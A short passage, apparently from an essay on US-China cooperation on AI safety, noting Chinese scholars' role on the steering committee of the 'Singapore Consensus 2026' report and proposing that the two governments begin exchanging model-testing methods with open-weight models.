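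Other Chinese scholars have worked with foreign colleagues on the technical questions. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen sat with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on AI safety research. Their participation doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but Zhou's proposal to recognise test results is close to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. The two governments could begin with open-weight models, which each can already run on its own computers.
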